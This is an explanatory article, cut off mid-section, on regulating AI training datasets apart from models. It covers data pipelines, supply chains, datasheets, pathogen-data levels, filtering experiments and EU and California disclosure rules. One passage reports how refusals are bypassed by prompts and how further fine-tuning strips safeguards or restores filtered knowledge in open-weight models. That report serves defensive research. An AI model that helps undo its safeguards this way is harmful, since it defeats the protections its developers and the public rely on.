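# Regulating AI training datasets separately from the models trained on them

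## What a training dataset is and what regulating it separately would mean

A training dataset is any collection of material that a developer uses to set or adjust the parameters of an AI model. Parameters are the numbers that determine what output the model produces from a given input, and a large language model has billions of them. The material can be text, images, sound, computer code, or records of which answers people preferred. Most AI rules govern the finished model or the product around it rather than the training data. They cover which uses are lawful, what tests a company must run before release, and who pays for an injury. A smaller and more scattered group of rules applies to the data. Some of these come from copyright, health or credit law and are older than the models they now affect.

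*AI Training Data Transparency*, a 2025 brief from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, gives the usual reasons for concern about training data. The data influences how a model behaves, and journalists and researchers have found copyrighted works, toxic content and photographs of people's identity documents in public datasets. Few explicit rules in the United States govern how developers collect such material. The effects a separate rule could have depend on what the "dataset" is at each stage of building a model and who has it.

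### From web page to model

Few developers publish enough to show the whole process. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a family of language models, and the institute released the data.

The team collected 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public repository of scraped web pages. Software then discarded spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. Programs made nearly all of these decisions. For a separate collection of academic PDFs, the team also used language models to find personal information, asking whether each document was of a type meant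 for the public. Under this test, a conference paper with its authors' names and employers could stay, but a bank statement could not.

Pre-training comes next. The developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more probable. After trillions of such predictions, the model can continue almost any text, though it does not yet answer questions reliably. Fine-tuning applies much the same procedure to a smaller set of questions with good answers. In preference training, each record holds a question and two answers, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. People can mark the better answer, but Ettinger and colleagues mostly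 did without them for their reasoning model, taking the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model.

Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a program or another model scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The records in this table are invented, but the sizes come from Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

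| Stage | One record | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A saved web page about tides, with its menus and cookie notice | 252.6 billion web documents |
| Cleaning and filtering | The same page, reduced to its paragraphs on tides | 9.7 billion web documents |
| Pre-training | That text, mixed with papers, code and encyclopedia entries | 3.87 billion documents, 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | "Why are there two high tides a day?" with one good answer | About 2.25 million examples |
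| Preference training | The same question with two answers: one explains both bulges of water (preferred), the other mentions only the Moon's pull (rejected) | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | "What is 17 times 24?" with a program that checks for 408 | About 105,000 prompts |

These differences in size determine which checks are feasible. Someone reading one record a minute would need under two working years to read the preference pairs and about 32,000 to read the pre-training documents. Anyone inspecting pre-training data must therefore sample it or rely on software. Fine-tuning data can also be large. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public project whose fine-tuning text came to 3.7 million conversations. The project's smaller model also drew on a pool of almost 44 million image-based examples.

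The training stages also overlap in the data they use. Both projects mixed some question-and-answer material into the later part of pre-training, so regulators writing a rule for "fine-tuning data" would have to decide whether it also covers that material in pre-training. "Training data" can also mean either the pool of data a developer holds or the mix the model actually trains on, and an accurate description of the pool can give a wrong picture of the mix. In Olmo 3, code made up about 1.5 per cent of the pool but 6.9 per cent of the mix, because the team repeated the files it valued.

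### Who holds the data

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) divides the data supply chain by role. Producers write posts, articles and research papers. Aggregators such as Common Crawl gather them, processors clean them, vendors sell them, and developers train on them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists Scale AI and Mercor among the firms that source and supply data for developers. Scale AI pays people to label existing material, and Mercor recruits specialists to write new material to order.

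*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) points out that one organisation can fill every role when it trains a model on its own records. When data is scraped from the whole web, the roles are spread among many organisations. Fine-tuning often happens further down the supply chain. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which make AI assistants for lawyers, adapt OpenAI's models with their own legal data, while the model's provider supplies the computing infrastructure. In such cases, a duty on "the developer" could miss the firm that chose the data, while a duty on "the holder" could cover both that firm and the model's provider.

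The holder may also have played no part in making the material. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, found that only 7 of 24 major data deals paid the original creators. Reddit, for instance, receives $60 million a year from Google for posts that its users wrote. Buyers cannot judge a dataset's quality without examining it, but a seller who lets them examine it also lets them copy it. Even a close examination will not show whether every item was lawfully obtained.

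Developers can also lose track of their own data. Xu and colleagues discarded the first training run of their smaller model partly because it had left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code without anyone noticing at the time. The files were scattered across personal directories, and there was no single list of them. This happened in a project committed to full openness, which suggests that requiring developers to keep an accurate inventory would have practical value.

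### When a rule is about the dataset

A dataset-level rule meets three conditions: its duty attaches to the data or to whoever holds it, someone can break it even if no model does any harm, and it still applies after the developer replaces the model.

Liability for pirated books is a clear example of a rule that applies to training data separately from the model. JCOTS reports that rulings in June 2025, in separate cases involving Meta and Anthropic, signalled that training on copyrighted works is fair use (the American exception that allows some copying without permission) if the developer obtained the works legally. The companies might still be liable for the pirated copies they acquired, even if the resulting chatbot never reproduces a line from any book, and scrapping the chatbot would not remove that liability.

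A ban on discriminatory hiring regulates an employer's conduct rather than its training data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues describe in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) how Amazon cancelled an automated hiring system that amplified gender bias. If an employer used such a system, it would break the law through its treatment of applicants. Storing the same skewed records without using them would not violate hiring law, and the employer could end the violation by replacing the model and keeping the records.

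Statutes often don't fully separate the regulation of datasets from the regulation of models. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, with twelve items of information such as the sources or owners of the data. A developer who publishes nothing violates the law even if the product is harmless, and a new model trained on the same data needs the same summary. But the law applies only to developers of generative systems, so a broker who holds identical data but trains no models doesn't have to publish a summary.

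Six instruments recur in law and in proposals:

- Description obliges a developer to give the public or an authority an account of the data.
- Inspection gives someone else access to the data and its records.
- Certification is a statement by an independent body that a dataset meets a stated standard.
- A copyright licence is a rights holder's permission to use a work.
- A permit is a public authority's permission to hold or use a dataset for a stated purpose.
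- Withdrawal takes an unlawful dataset out of use, and may extend to models trained on it.

Writers on AI use "licensing" to mean either permission from an owner or permission from the state. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas use it for deals in which an owner sells access to its material and no official approves the sale, such as the one between News Corp and OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years. When Hausenloy and colleagues mention licensing as a way to regulate advanced models, they mean permission from the state. Having one kind of permission does not give a company the other. A company that has paid a hospital for scans may still need an authority's approval to use patients' data, and that approval would not settle who owns the copyright in a journal article stored with the scans.

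### Datasheets

The idea that a dataset should come with its own documentation owes much to Gebru and colleagues, who circulated a first draft in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021. They borrowed it from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet for a dataset has seven groups of questions: motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions include who funded the dataset, whether the people in it knew of the collection and consented to it, and which tasks it should not be used for.

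"Datasheets for Datasets" reports trials of its questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, and the results are relevant to any disclosure law. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the authors spread them through the other sections. After outside lawyers commented, the authors also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with questions about the relevant facts. Microsoft, Google and IBM began piloting datasheets internally, and other researchers produced shorter versions, such as data cards and "nutrition labels".

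Gebru and colleagues did not offer the datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains. They also warned that its answers could expose an organisation to legal risk, which gives the person filling it in a reason to be vague. The comparison with electronics is limited because international standards specify how to test a capacitor, and datasets had nothing similar in 2018. JCOTS could still find no accepted standard for training-data transparency in 2025.

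Dataset documentation has been patchy since then. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared the documents that accompany public datasets and found that the sections on uses were the most complete and those on collection and processing the least, often containing no information at all. Regulators need the collection information more, because a dataset's lawfulness usually depends on how it was collected.

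### Data that does not sit still

Datasheets are also designed for fairly stable files. Gebru and colleagues conceded that streams and other fast-changing datasets would need different questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) extends the point to data governance as a whole, which developed around records with an owner, a location and a lifecycle, whereas generative systems keep producing new information.

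Pre-training data mostly fits the older picture of a dataset fixed before training. Xu and colleagues, for example, froze the list of datasets before each pre-training stage began. Synthetic data, which is data written by a model, can fit it too. Other models wrote many of the answers in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set before the training that used them, and an inspector can open the file. (Synthetic data may still weaken attempts to control what a model learns by restricting its data sources.) The older picture is harder to apply when the model being trained writes its own data during training.

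The Swiss project used both kinds of preference training. In the offline version, the team prepared a fixed file of 245,898 pairs. In the online version, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, another model scored them, and the best and worst became a pair. After training on those pairs, the updated model wrote the next batch. The smaller Apertus model went through only the online version, with twelve answers to each of 242,688 prompts, or about 2.9 million answers. The project has published the offline pairs, but an inspector who sampled them would see the prompts used to train the smaller model and not the answers.

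Developers have good reason to use online training. In a comparison that started both methods from the same fine-tuned model, online training raised the score on an instruction-following test to 86, while offline training left it at about 80.

In reinforcement learning, each stored record consists of a task and a way to score the model's attempts at it. In a more elaborate "environment", the model runs code or calls other software, and each action affects what it encounters next. The Swiss team assembled 349,300 prompts, and the smaller model generated roughly a million attempts at them during its training run.

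Before training starts, a regulator could examine the prompts, the scoring programs and any judging model, and a certificate or permit issued at that point could cover only these. The regulator could inspect the attempts only afterwards, and only if the law required the developer to keep them. Storing them would be practical, since a million attempts would take up well under 100 gigabytes at the average length that Ettinger and colleagues report for their reasoning models. A greater difficulty is that the attempts are specific to one model at one moment in its training. A different model would produce different data from the same prompts, so a rule about those records comes close to being a rule about the model.

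## Proposals to reduce AI risk by governing data

Most existing law on training data protects people with a stake in the material, such as authors, patients or the subjects of photographs. Some researchers instead want data rules that keep models from acquiring dangerous abilities and give authorities early notice when a developer is building such abilities. Hausenloy and colleagues published the broadest proposal in December 2024 and revised it in June 2025.

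Proponents argue that a model's abilities come from its data and are hard to remove once the model has them. A company can train a finished model to refuse questions about weapons, but users keep finding prompts that get past the refusals. If the company also publishes the model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download, outsiders can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier safeguards for such models and found that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently undid them. The company also can't recall the downloaded copies. If it had left the dangerous material out of the training data, outsiders would have to supply the knowledge themselves.

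### Five duties along the supply chain

Hausenloy and colleagues list fifteen mechanisms for governing data and develop five. They begin with four properties that make data hard to govern. Data is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use doesn't prevent another's. It is often non-excludable, because the holder of a public web page can do little to stop others from using it. It is also easy to copy, and models can increasingly synthesise it.

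Data producers can plant canary tokens, which are unique strings of characters, in their material to detect whether developers train on it. If a model later reproduces a string or assigns it a suspiciously high probability, the developer probably trained on that material. The tokens don't stop developers from using public data, and a developer who knows what a string looks like can delete it and keep the rest.

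Developers would have to use software to filter malicious content out of their pre-training and post-training datasets. (Post-training covers fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.) Filtering suits material that is easy to copy, because a harmful document may be on thousands of websites. No authority could find every copy, but a developer can delete all the copies in its own datasets.

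Under the reporting duty, developers and vendors would tell an auditor what is in their datasets, because data is easy to copy and use in secret. The proposal leaves open who the auditor would be, since it describes a third party in the introduction and the government in the main text. A private auditor would see only what its client or a statute let it see. A government could demand the files, but it would then hold a central store of valuable and possibly hazardous datasets that would attract thieves.

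The security duty covers datasets and the algorithms that generate synthetic data. A thief who copies a dataset leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. The algorithms need protection too, because someone who steals one can generate as much new data as they like.

Know-your-customer checks, which banks already carry out, would require dataset vendors to identify buyers before selling to them, while the vendors can still refuse. The checks would not restrict access to Common Crawl and other collections that anyone can download for free, so they would mostly affect specialised fine-tuning and preference data, which developers often pay for.

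The duties to secure data and check customers work against someone who ignores the rules, as long as the data holder obeys them. The duties to filter data and report on it work only if the developer is honest or an inspector can discover what the developer left out of its report.

### Small models and specific data

Many rules for advanced AI apply only above a threshold of computing power. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications performed during training. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used 10²⁶. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) objects that such thresholds miss small models whose training data makes them capable. It also shows how arbitrary the thresholds can be. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations and Gemini 1.5 at 5 × 10²⁵, which would place both above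 the EU threshold but below the US one.

Their main example is image segmentation, which means outlining an object in a picture and has military uses such as targeting. Google's PaliGemma, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4 on a standard test of how well the outline overlaps the correct one. UniLSeg, a more specialised model from Chinese and Hong Kong researchers, scored 81.7 with only 170 million parameters. Gupta and colleagues also cite a fine-tuning method that made a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters better at answering questions from documents than GPT-3.5, a generally much stronger model.

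Proponents of governing data add that AI models keep getting more efficient. In less than a year, researchers raised accuracy on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, from 81.8% to 84.4% while cutting the operations needed from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Those figures are for processing a single image, whereas the legal thresholds cover all of training. The trend shows that a fixed threshold will become outdated, but not that any particular dangerous model fell below one.

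The paper's introduction says it includes experiments on dataset size, but it contains none and relies on results that other researchers had published. The 2024 results show that parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, but they don't show that data is a good one, because UniLSeg and PaliGemma differ in design as well as in size and data. A proper test would train the same model on two versions of a dataset, as later experiments on filtering did.

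LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* partly answers the complaint about thresholds. It treats training compute as a proxy for capability and the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny of a model. Such a trigger can be useful for large general models even if it misses small specialised ones. Another measure would have to cover the small models, and a rule about the specialised data is an obvious candidate.

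Gupta and colleagues propose a modest legal change. They would extend existing statutes that restrict personal information, child sexual abuse material and classified documents to cover the use of such data in models, instead of writing new definitions of a "frontier" model. They also want standard documentation for datasets, including provenance and a ranking of the risky information inside. Finally, they sketch a way of evaluating a model together with its data, which would help decide whether the developer should shrink the model or prune the dataset.

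Proponents of regulating even small amounts of harmful data argue that diluting it with ordinary data doesn't work. Large models are more likely to memorise unusual or duplicated items than typical ones, so they can memorise a few harmful records among billions of ordinary ones. Extending existing statutes makes most sense where the law already restricts the material itself. It makes less sense for much hazardous science, which is generally lawful to possess and can help both vaccine researchers and people planning attacks.

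### Can anyone control data?

Even people who accept the safety argument may doubt that any authority could enforce the rules, because datasets are easy to store and copy. The text in Olmo 3's pre-training mix would take up roughly 25 terabytes, which fits on a couple of hard drives, and a dataset that teaches one specialised subject can fit on a memory stick. Copies are identical to the original, so a single leak is enough to undermine a restriction, and a court order can't reach copies if nobody knows who holds them. Developers can also choose which files to show inspectors.

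Synthetic data makes restrictions on datasets harder to enforce. A developer who can't obtain a restricted dataset can use a model trained on it to generate a replacement. The new text contains no canary, did not come from a vendor, and has a provenance record that accurately lists a model as its source. *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* (Thakur and Hausenloy) acknowledges that synthetic data may weaken controls on both data and compute, and lists three dangers: it can help malicious actors, introduce unintended biases, and let a model's values drift.

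They reply that synthetic data can also help with governance, because it can include examples that train a model to withstand attacks, correct its biases or reinforce its intended values. This helps developers who want a safe model, but it does little to stop a developer who wants a dangerous one. A better answer to evasion is to filter the training data of the strongest models. A model can't write out specialised facts it never learned, so filtering would also limit what others can extract from these models. This works only until somebody releases a capable model trained on unfiltered data.

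Harm can also come from combining harmless sources. Gupta and colleagues, who favour data rules, acknowledge this problem, which they call "derivation". Their example is a model that combines ideas from a physics textbook and a chemistry textbook to work out how to build a toy rocket. Neither book is objectionable, so a filter that judges documents one at a time would not remove either. They also admit that an auditor can check whether the data contained a phone number far more easily than whether a model could infer something new from the data.

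They answer that ranking the risky information in each dataset would give a first approximation of what a model might derive. They say this assumes that powerful models can't reason about the world without having memorised some data, and that the analysis would need revisiting if models learned to generalise from very little. Models have become much better at combining information since 2024, so the objection is now stronger.

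Hausenloy and colleagues concede that data has properties that make it hard to govern. They respond by placing duties on aggregators, vendors and large developers, which are easier to find than files because they have addresses, staff and contracts. A determined group could still share a dataset in secret, but without the vendors and hosting services that make large-scale collection convenient. Good data is also expensive to make. O'Brien and colleagues note that a set of fairly harmless stand-in documents on hazardous topics, with the accompanying tests, cost its makers over $200,000. Rules can apply when such a collection is first created, even though copying it afterwards is almost free.

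Computing power is easier to govern than data in nearly every respect. Chips are physical objects, so authorities can count them and stop them at a border, and a chip in one data centre is unavailable to a rival elsewhere. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The compute used in a training run can also be measured as a single number. Data has no equivalent unit, and a terabyte of recipes may matter less than a folder of laboratory results. However, the number of operations does not show what a model learned. The two kinds of control therefore serve different purposes, and data rules look most promising where the material is scarce, costly to produce and held by few people.

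### Restricting new data about pathogens

Biological foundation models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures much as language models learn from text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request. It therefore places most of the burden of safety on outside controls, including controls on training data.

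More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) presents the most developed scheme, which sorts data into five "biosecurity data levels" (BDLs) according to what a model might learn from it. The name imitates the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond.

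| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities and hardware keys |
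| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect people | Users with approval for the particular use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Traits of enhanced variants from families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening beforehand, under the closest monitoring |

The upper levels require "trusted research environments", where scientists run their code on the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers already use similar systems. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop scientists from exporting the weights of models they trained there on the most hazardous data. The dataset rule would then restrict models too, because weights can carry information from the data out of the environment as easily as a file can.

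Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as recipients of federal grants. If Congress were slow to act, the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American biomedical research, could issue a first version.

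Bloomfield and colleagues designed their proposal in reaction to older systems of research oversight, which they fault for vague standards, slow decisions and regulators who also fund the work. But their own draft is also vague. It defines each restricted level by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model, even though they criticise policies that rely on what scientists have "reasonably anticipated". They leave the Board to replace this with objective criteria, such as named virus families and quantities of data.

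The scheme covers only newly created data, so it does not require recalling files that thousands of laboratories already hold, which would be infeasible. However, BDL-1 would have limited effect at first, because public databases already contain many viral sequences. The upper levels could have more effect, because they cover experimental measurements that laboratories have not yet made. The Board would also have to lift restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly saves lives.

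The scheme's effectiveness depends on whether its levels match what models learn from each kind of data. It assumes that measurements of what a virus does are especially important, and that sequences alone reveal much less. The proposal acknowledges that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses survive and reproduce. If this ability becomes common, the lower levels will be too lax. The proposal describes the levels as hypotheses and calls for experiments that train models with and without particular datasets.

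*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether language models refuse dangerous biological questions, makes a related proposal for text. Developers would remove one class of content from pre-training data and open another to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. Systems for checking scientists' affiliations exist in neighbouring fields, but according to *BioTIER*, nobody has deployed one systematically for AI and biosecurity.

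### What happens when developers leave data out

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest open experiment of this kind on language models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, which is specialised biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 specialised papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, are added to the training set without further checks. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts and a language model, then determines which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power required for training the model. For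 the main pre-training data, however, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the total. The same share of Olmo 3's pre-training documents would be about 326 million, most of them probably harmless.

The team then tested what the models knew. On the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge, choosing the longest answer every time scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and built a second version in which the model rates each answer separately. On the second version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but retained more of this knowledge than models given a special safeguard after training. The team saw no loss on general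 tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

When the team tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of specialised text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training did. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly broke one of those safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. Models of this size also could not derive those facts from the remaining nine-tenths of the documents, though a larger model might.

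O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each attempt used about 1/800,000 of the compute in the EU's threshold, and the model's original training used less than 1/400, so that threshold would have covered neither. Getting good data is the attacker's likely obstacle, and the biosecurity levels would make it harder.

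Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, which the models used well. A model that can search the web or a private library may therefore recover much of what its developer left out. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination of filtering and safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied passage. A rule that covers only training data can't solve this problem. Gupta and colleagues had anticipated it by defining "data" to include whatever a model receives in use.

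The benefit also seems limited to factual knowledge. Other teams that filtered out toxic or generally harmful text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no special knowledge. They also suspect that some exposure to bad behaviour helps a model recognise it. If they are right, a legal duty to remove all "malicious content" could make some models less safe.

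In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a finer method on smaller models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology. Their filter marks the individual words and phrases that concern medicine instead of discarding whole articles. During training, they either hid those tokens from the model or let the model read them without learning to predict them.

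The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. For whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as models grew, which suggests that results from small models may carry over to larger ones. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and caused no measurable loss in other subjects. It also made the model easier to train to refuse medical questions, whereas the document-filtered model began refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

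Rathi and Radford's results on later training are less favourable to whole-document filtering than those of *Deep Ignorance*. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much further training when tokens had been hidden as when a leading method had erased the knowledge from a finished model. When whole documents had been removed, it took only 1.5 times as much. The two teams used different subjects, models and baselines. Rathi and Radford also chose, for each model, the training settings that restored the knowledge fastest, which may explain part of the difference. *DETER*, a November 2026 paper on suppressing knowledge during pre-training, cites evidence that stronger settings can greatly reduce the durability that earlier studies reported. Any legal standard for resistance would have to specify how much effort testers must put into restoring the knowledge.

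Token filtering also complicates a rule about the dataset. If the model processes the medical passages during training without learning to predict them, the passages stay in the files, where an inspector would find them and might conclude that the developer had broken the rule. The protection lies in the training program, so a rule that covers only the contents of the files would favour the cruder method of removing material from them. The same applies to methods that keep unwanted knowledge in a separable part of the model. According to *DETER*, one of these can outperform filtering when the data labels are imperfect, as labels for billions of documents always will be. However, Rathi and Radford found that a filter with poor labels can still work if it removes more and the model trains with enough compute.

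Evidence from biological models is more mixed. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the protein generator ESM3 and the genomic model Evo 2, whose developers left out classes of viral data. Both models did worse on tasks involving the missing viruses, which supports the idea that this data matters. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 on part of the omitted data, and its predictions about the rest improved. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that the effect of leaving viral data out of a genomic model did not last through brief further training. These studies measured how well the models predict biological data, which is easier than designing a working pathogen. Still, they give little reason to expect that the resistance seen in language models will carry over to biology, where related organisms share so much of their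 sequence. They also suggest that a developer's decision to leave data out needs support from controls on the data itself.

Most leading developers already do some filtering, though not always of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sensitive personal information and sexually explicit material from pre-training data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found that several companies mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result.

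## Laws that require developers to describe their training data

Few developers volunteer a useful account of their training data. The European Union and California now require developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a model. Neither law prohibits training on any kind of data. A developer could comply with both by accurately listing a collection of pirated books, although the listing would help authors sue.

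### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. This includes developers who give their models away. They must use a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), copyright owners and people whose personal data is in a dataset could use the summaries to enforce their rights. Companies that build on a model could judge how diverse its data is, and customers could learn whether a developer trained on their conversations.

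The template covers every stage of training, but not documents that a model only looks up while answering a question. It begins with the developer, the model, its release date and any earlier model it was built on, followed by the languages and types of content in the data. The developer reports the size of the data by ticking one of three ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would cover both Olmo 3, which was trained on 5.93 trillion, and a model trained on a five-thousandth as much.

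The main part of the template asks where the data came from, and the detail required depends on the source.

| Source | What the developer must state specifically | What may stay general or unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each dataset that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images, with a link if there is one | The smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether such deals exist, and whether they cover text, images or other media | The sellers, prices and contents |
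| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones, if they are already publicly known | All the others |
| Websites the developer scraped | The names of its crawlers (the programs that fetch pages), the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The remaining domains and all individual pages |
| Users of the developer's products | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services | The services, which it can describe in general terms |
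| Text or images made by other AI models | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that produced them | Models that are not on the market |
| Other sources, such as scanned books or work by paid labellers | Whether it used any | The details, which it can give as a narrative |

Small companies can list only the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is lower. In the last part of the template, developers describe how they respected opt-outs, which let European rights holders refuse to have their work mined, and how they removed illegal content. This part doesn't cover data that they selected or left out to change the model's abilities, so a developer could filter out all lawful material on hazardous biology, or none of it, without saying so.

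Developers objected that the summaries could expose trade secrets, and the Commission adjusted the template in response. The template requires little detail about licensed data, because rights holders already know about their own deals, and more about public datasets, because their contents are not secret. It does not require the exact mix of sources, which is among the details competitors would most like to know.

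Under this compromise, a developer who scrapes a newspaper's website must list the domain if it is among the largest sources, but a developer who gets the same articles from Common Crawl has to name only Common Crawl, because the template treats it as a public dataset. The list also gives domains only at the level of "example.com", so a writer whose blog is hosted on a large platform would find only the platform's name. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

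Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish the summary by the time they release a new model in the EU. For older models, they have until 2 August 2027 and may declare gaps where the information no longer exists or would be too burdensome to recover. A company that modifies another developer's model enough to become responsible for the result has to describe only the data it added.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office will check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check work by work whether particular content was used. Such checks would be a huge task, but without them, a summary that looks complete but omits a dataset could pass unless someone outside the office noticed.

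### The first European summaries

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared five days after enforcement began. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for summaries by hand and graded them against the text of the Act and the Commission's notice. It found 39, evaluated 38 and judged that another 20 models should have had one, not counting models with a 2027 deadline. Most summaries got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab called the analysis preliminary, and the grades are one critical group's judgement, which makes them harder to check than its specific findings.

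Some of these concern information the template plainly requests. No developer listed the websites it had crawled. Mistral, a French developer, did not give the names of its crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but did not give the version, so nobody can look up which pages that version contained. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take certain steps to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. xAI's summary for its Grok model did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, which the template names as an example of illegal content.

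The count of missing summaries is less certain. Google, Anthropic and Mistral had put theirs on separate pages that the lab found almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page. Some of the 20 missing summaries may therefore be on pages the lab did not check. The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab conceded that Sol might not need its own if Luna was the base model. Even then, the Commission's notice requires a shared summary to name every model it covers.

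Google used one document for a whole family of models. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, which often revealed important differences between them. This suggests that more detail is feasible. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had recently released models.

The lab is sharing its findings with the AI Office. The Commission has also used its new powers for the first time, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and respect for copyright, but she did not name them. The copyright requests may lead to questions about the summaries, but the case described in Euronews' *EU’s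 AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns incidents at AI companies, not poor descriptions of data.

### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, has required developers to describe their training data since 1 January 2026. The law applies to generative AI released since 2022 that the public in California can use, whether free or paid. It also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*). Small companies and developers of open-weight models get no general exemption (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

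The summary must cover twelve items. Four describe the contents:

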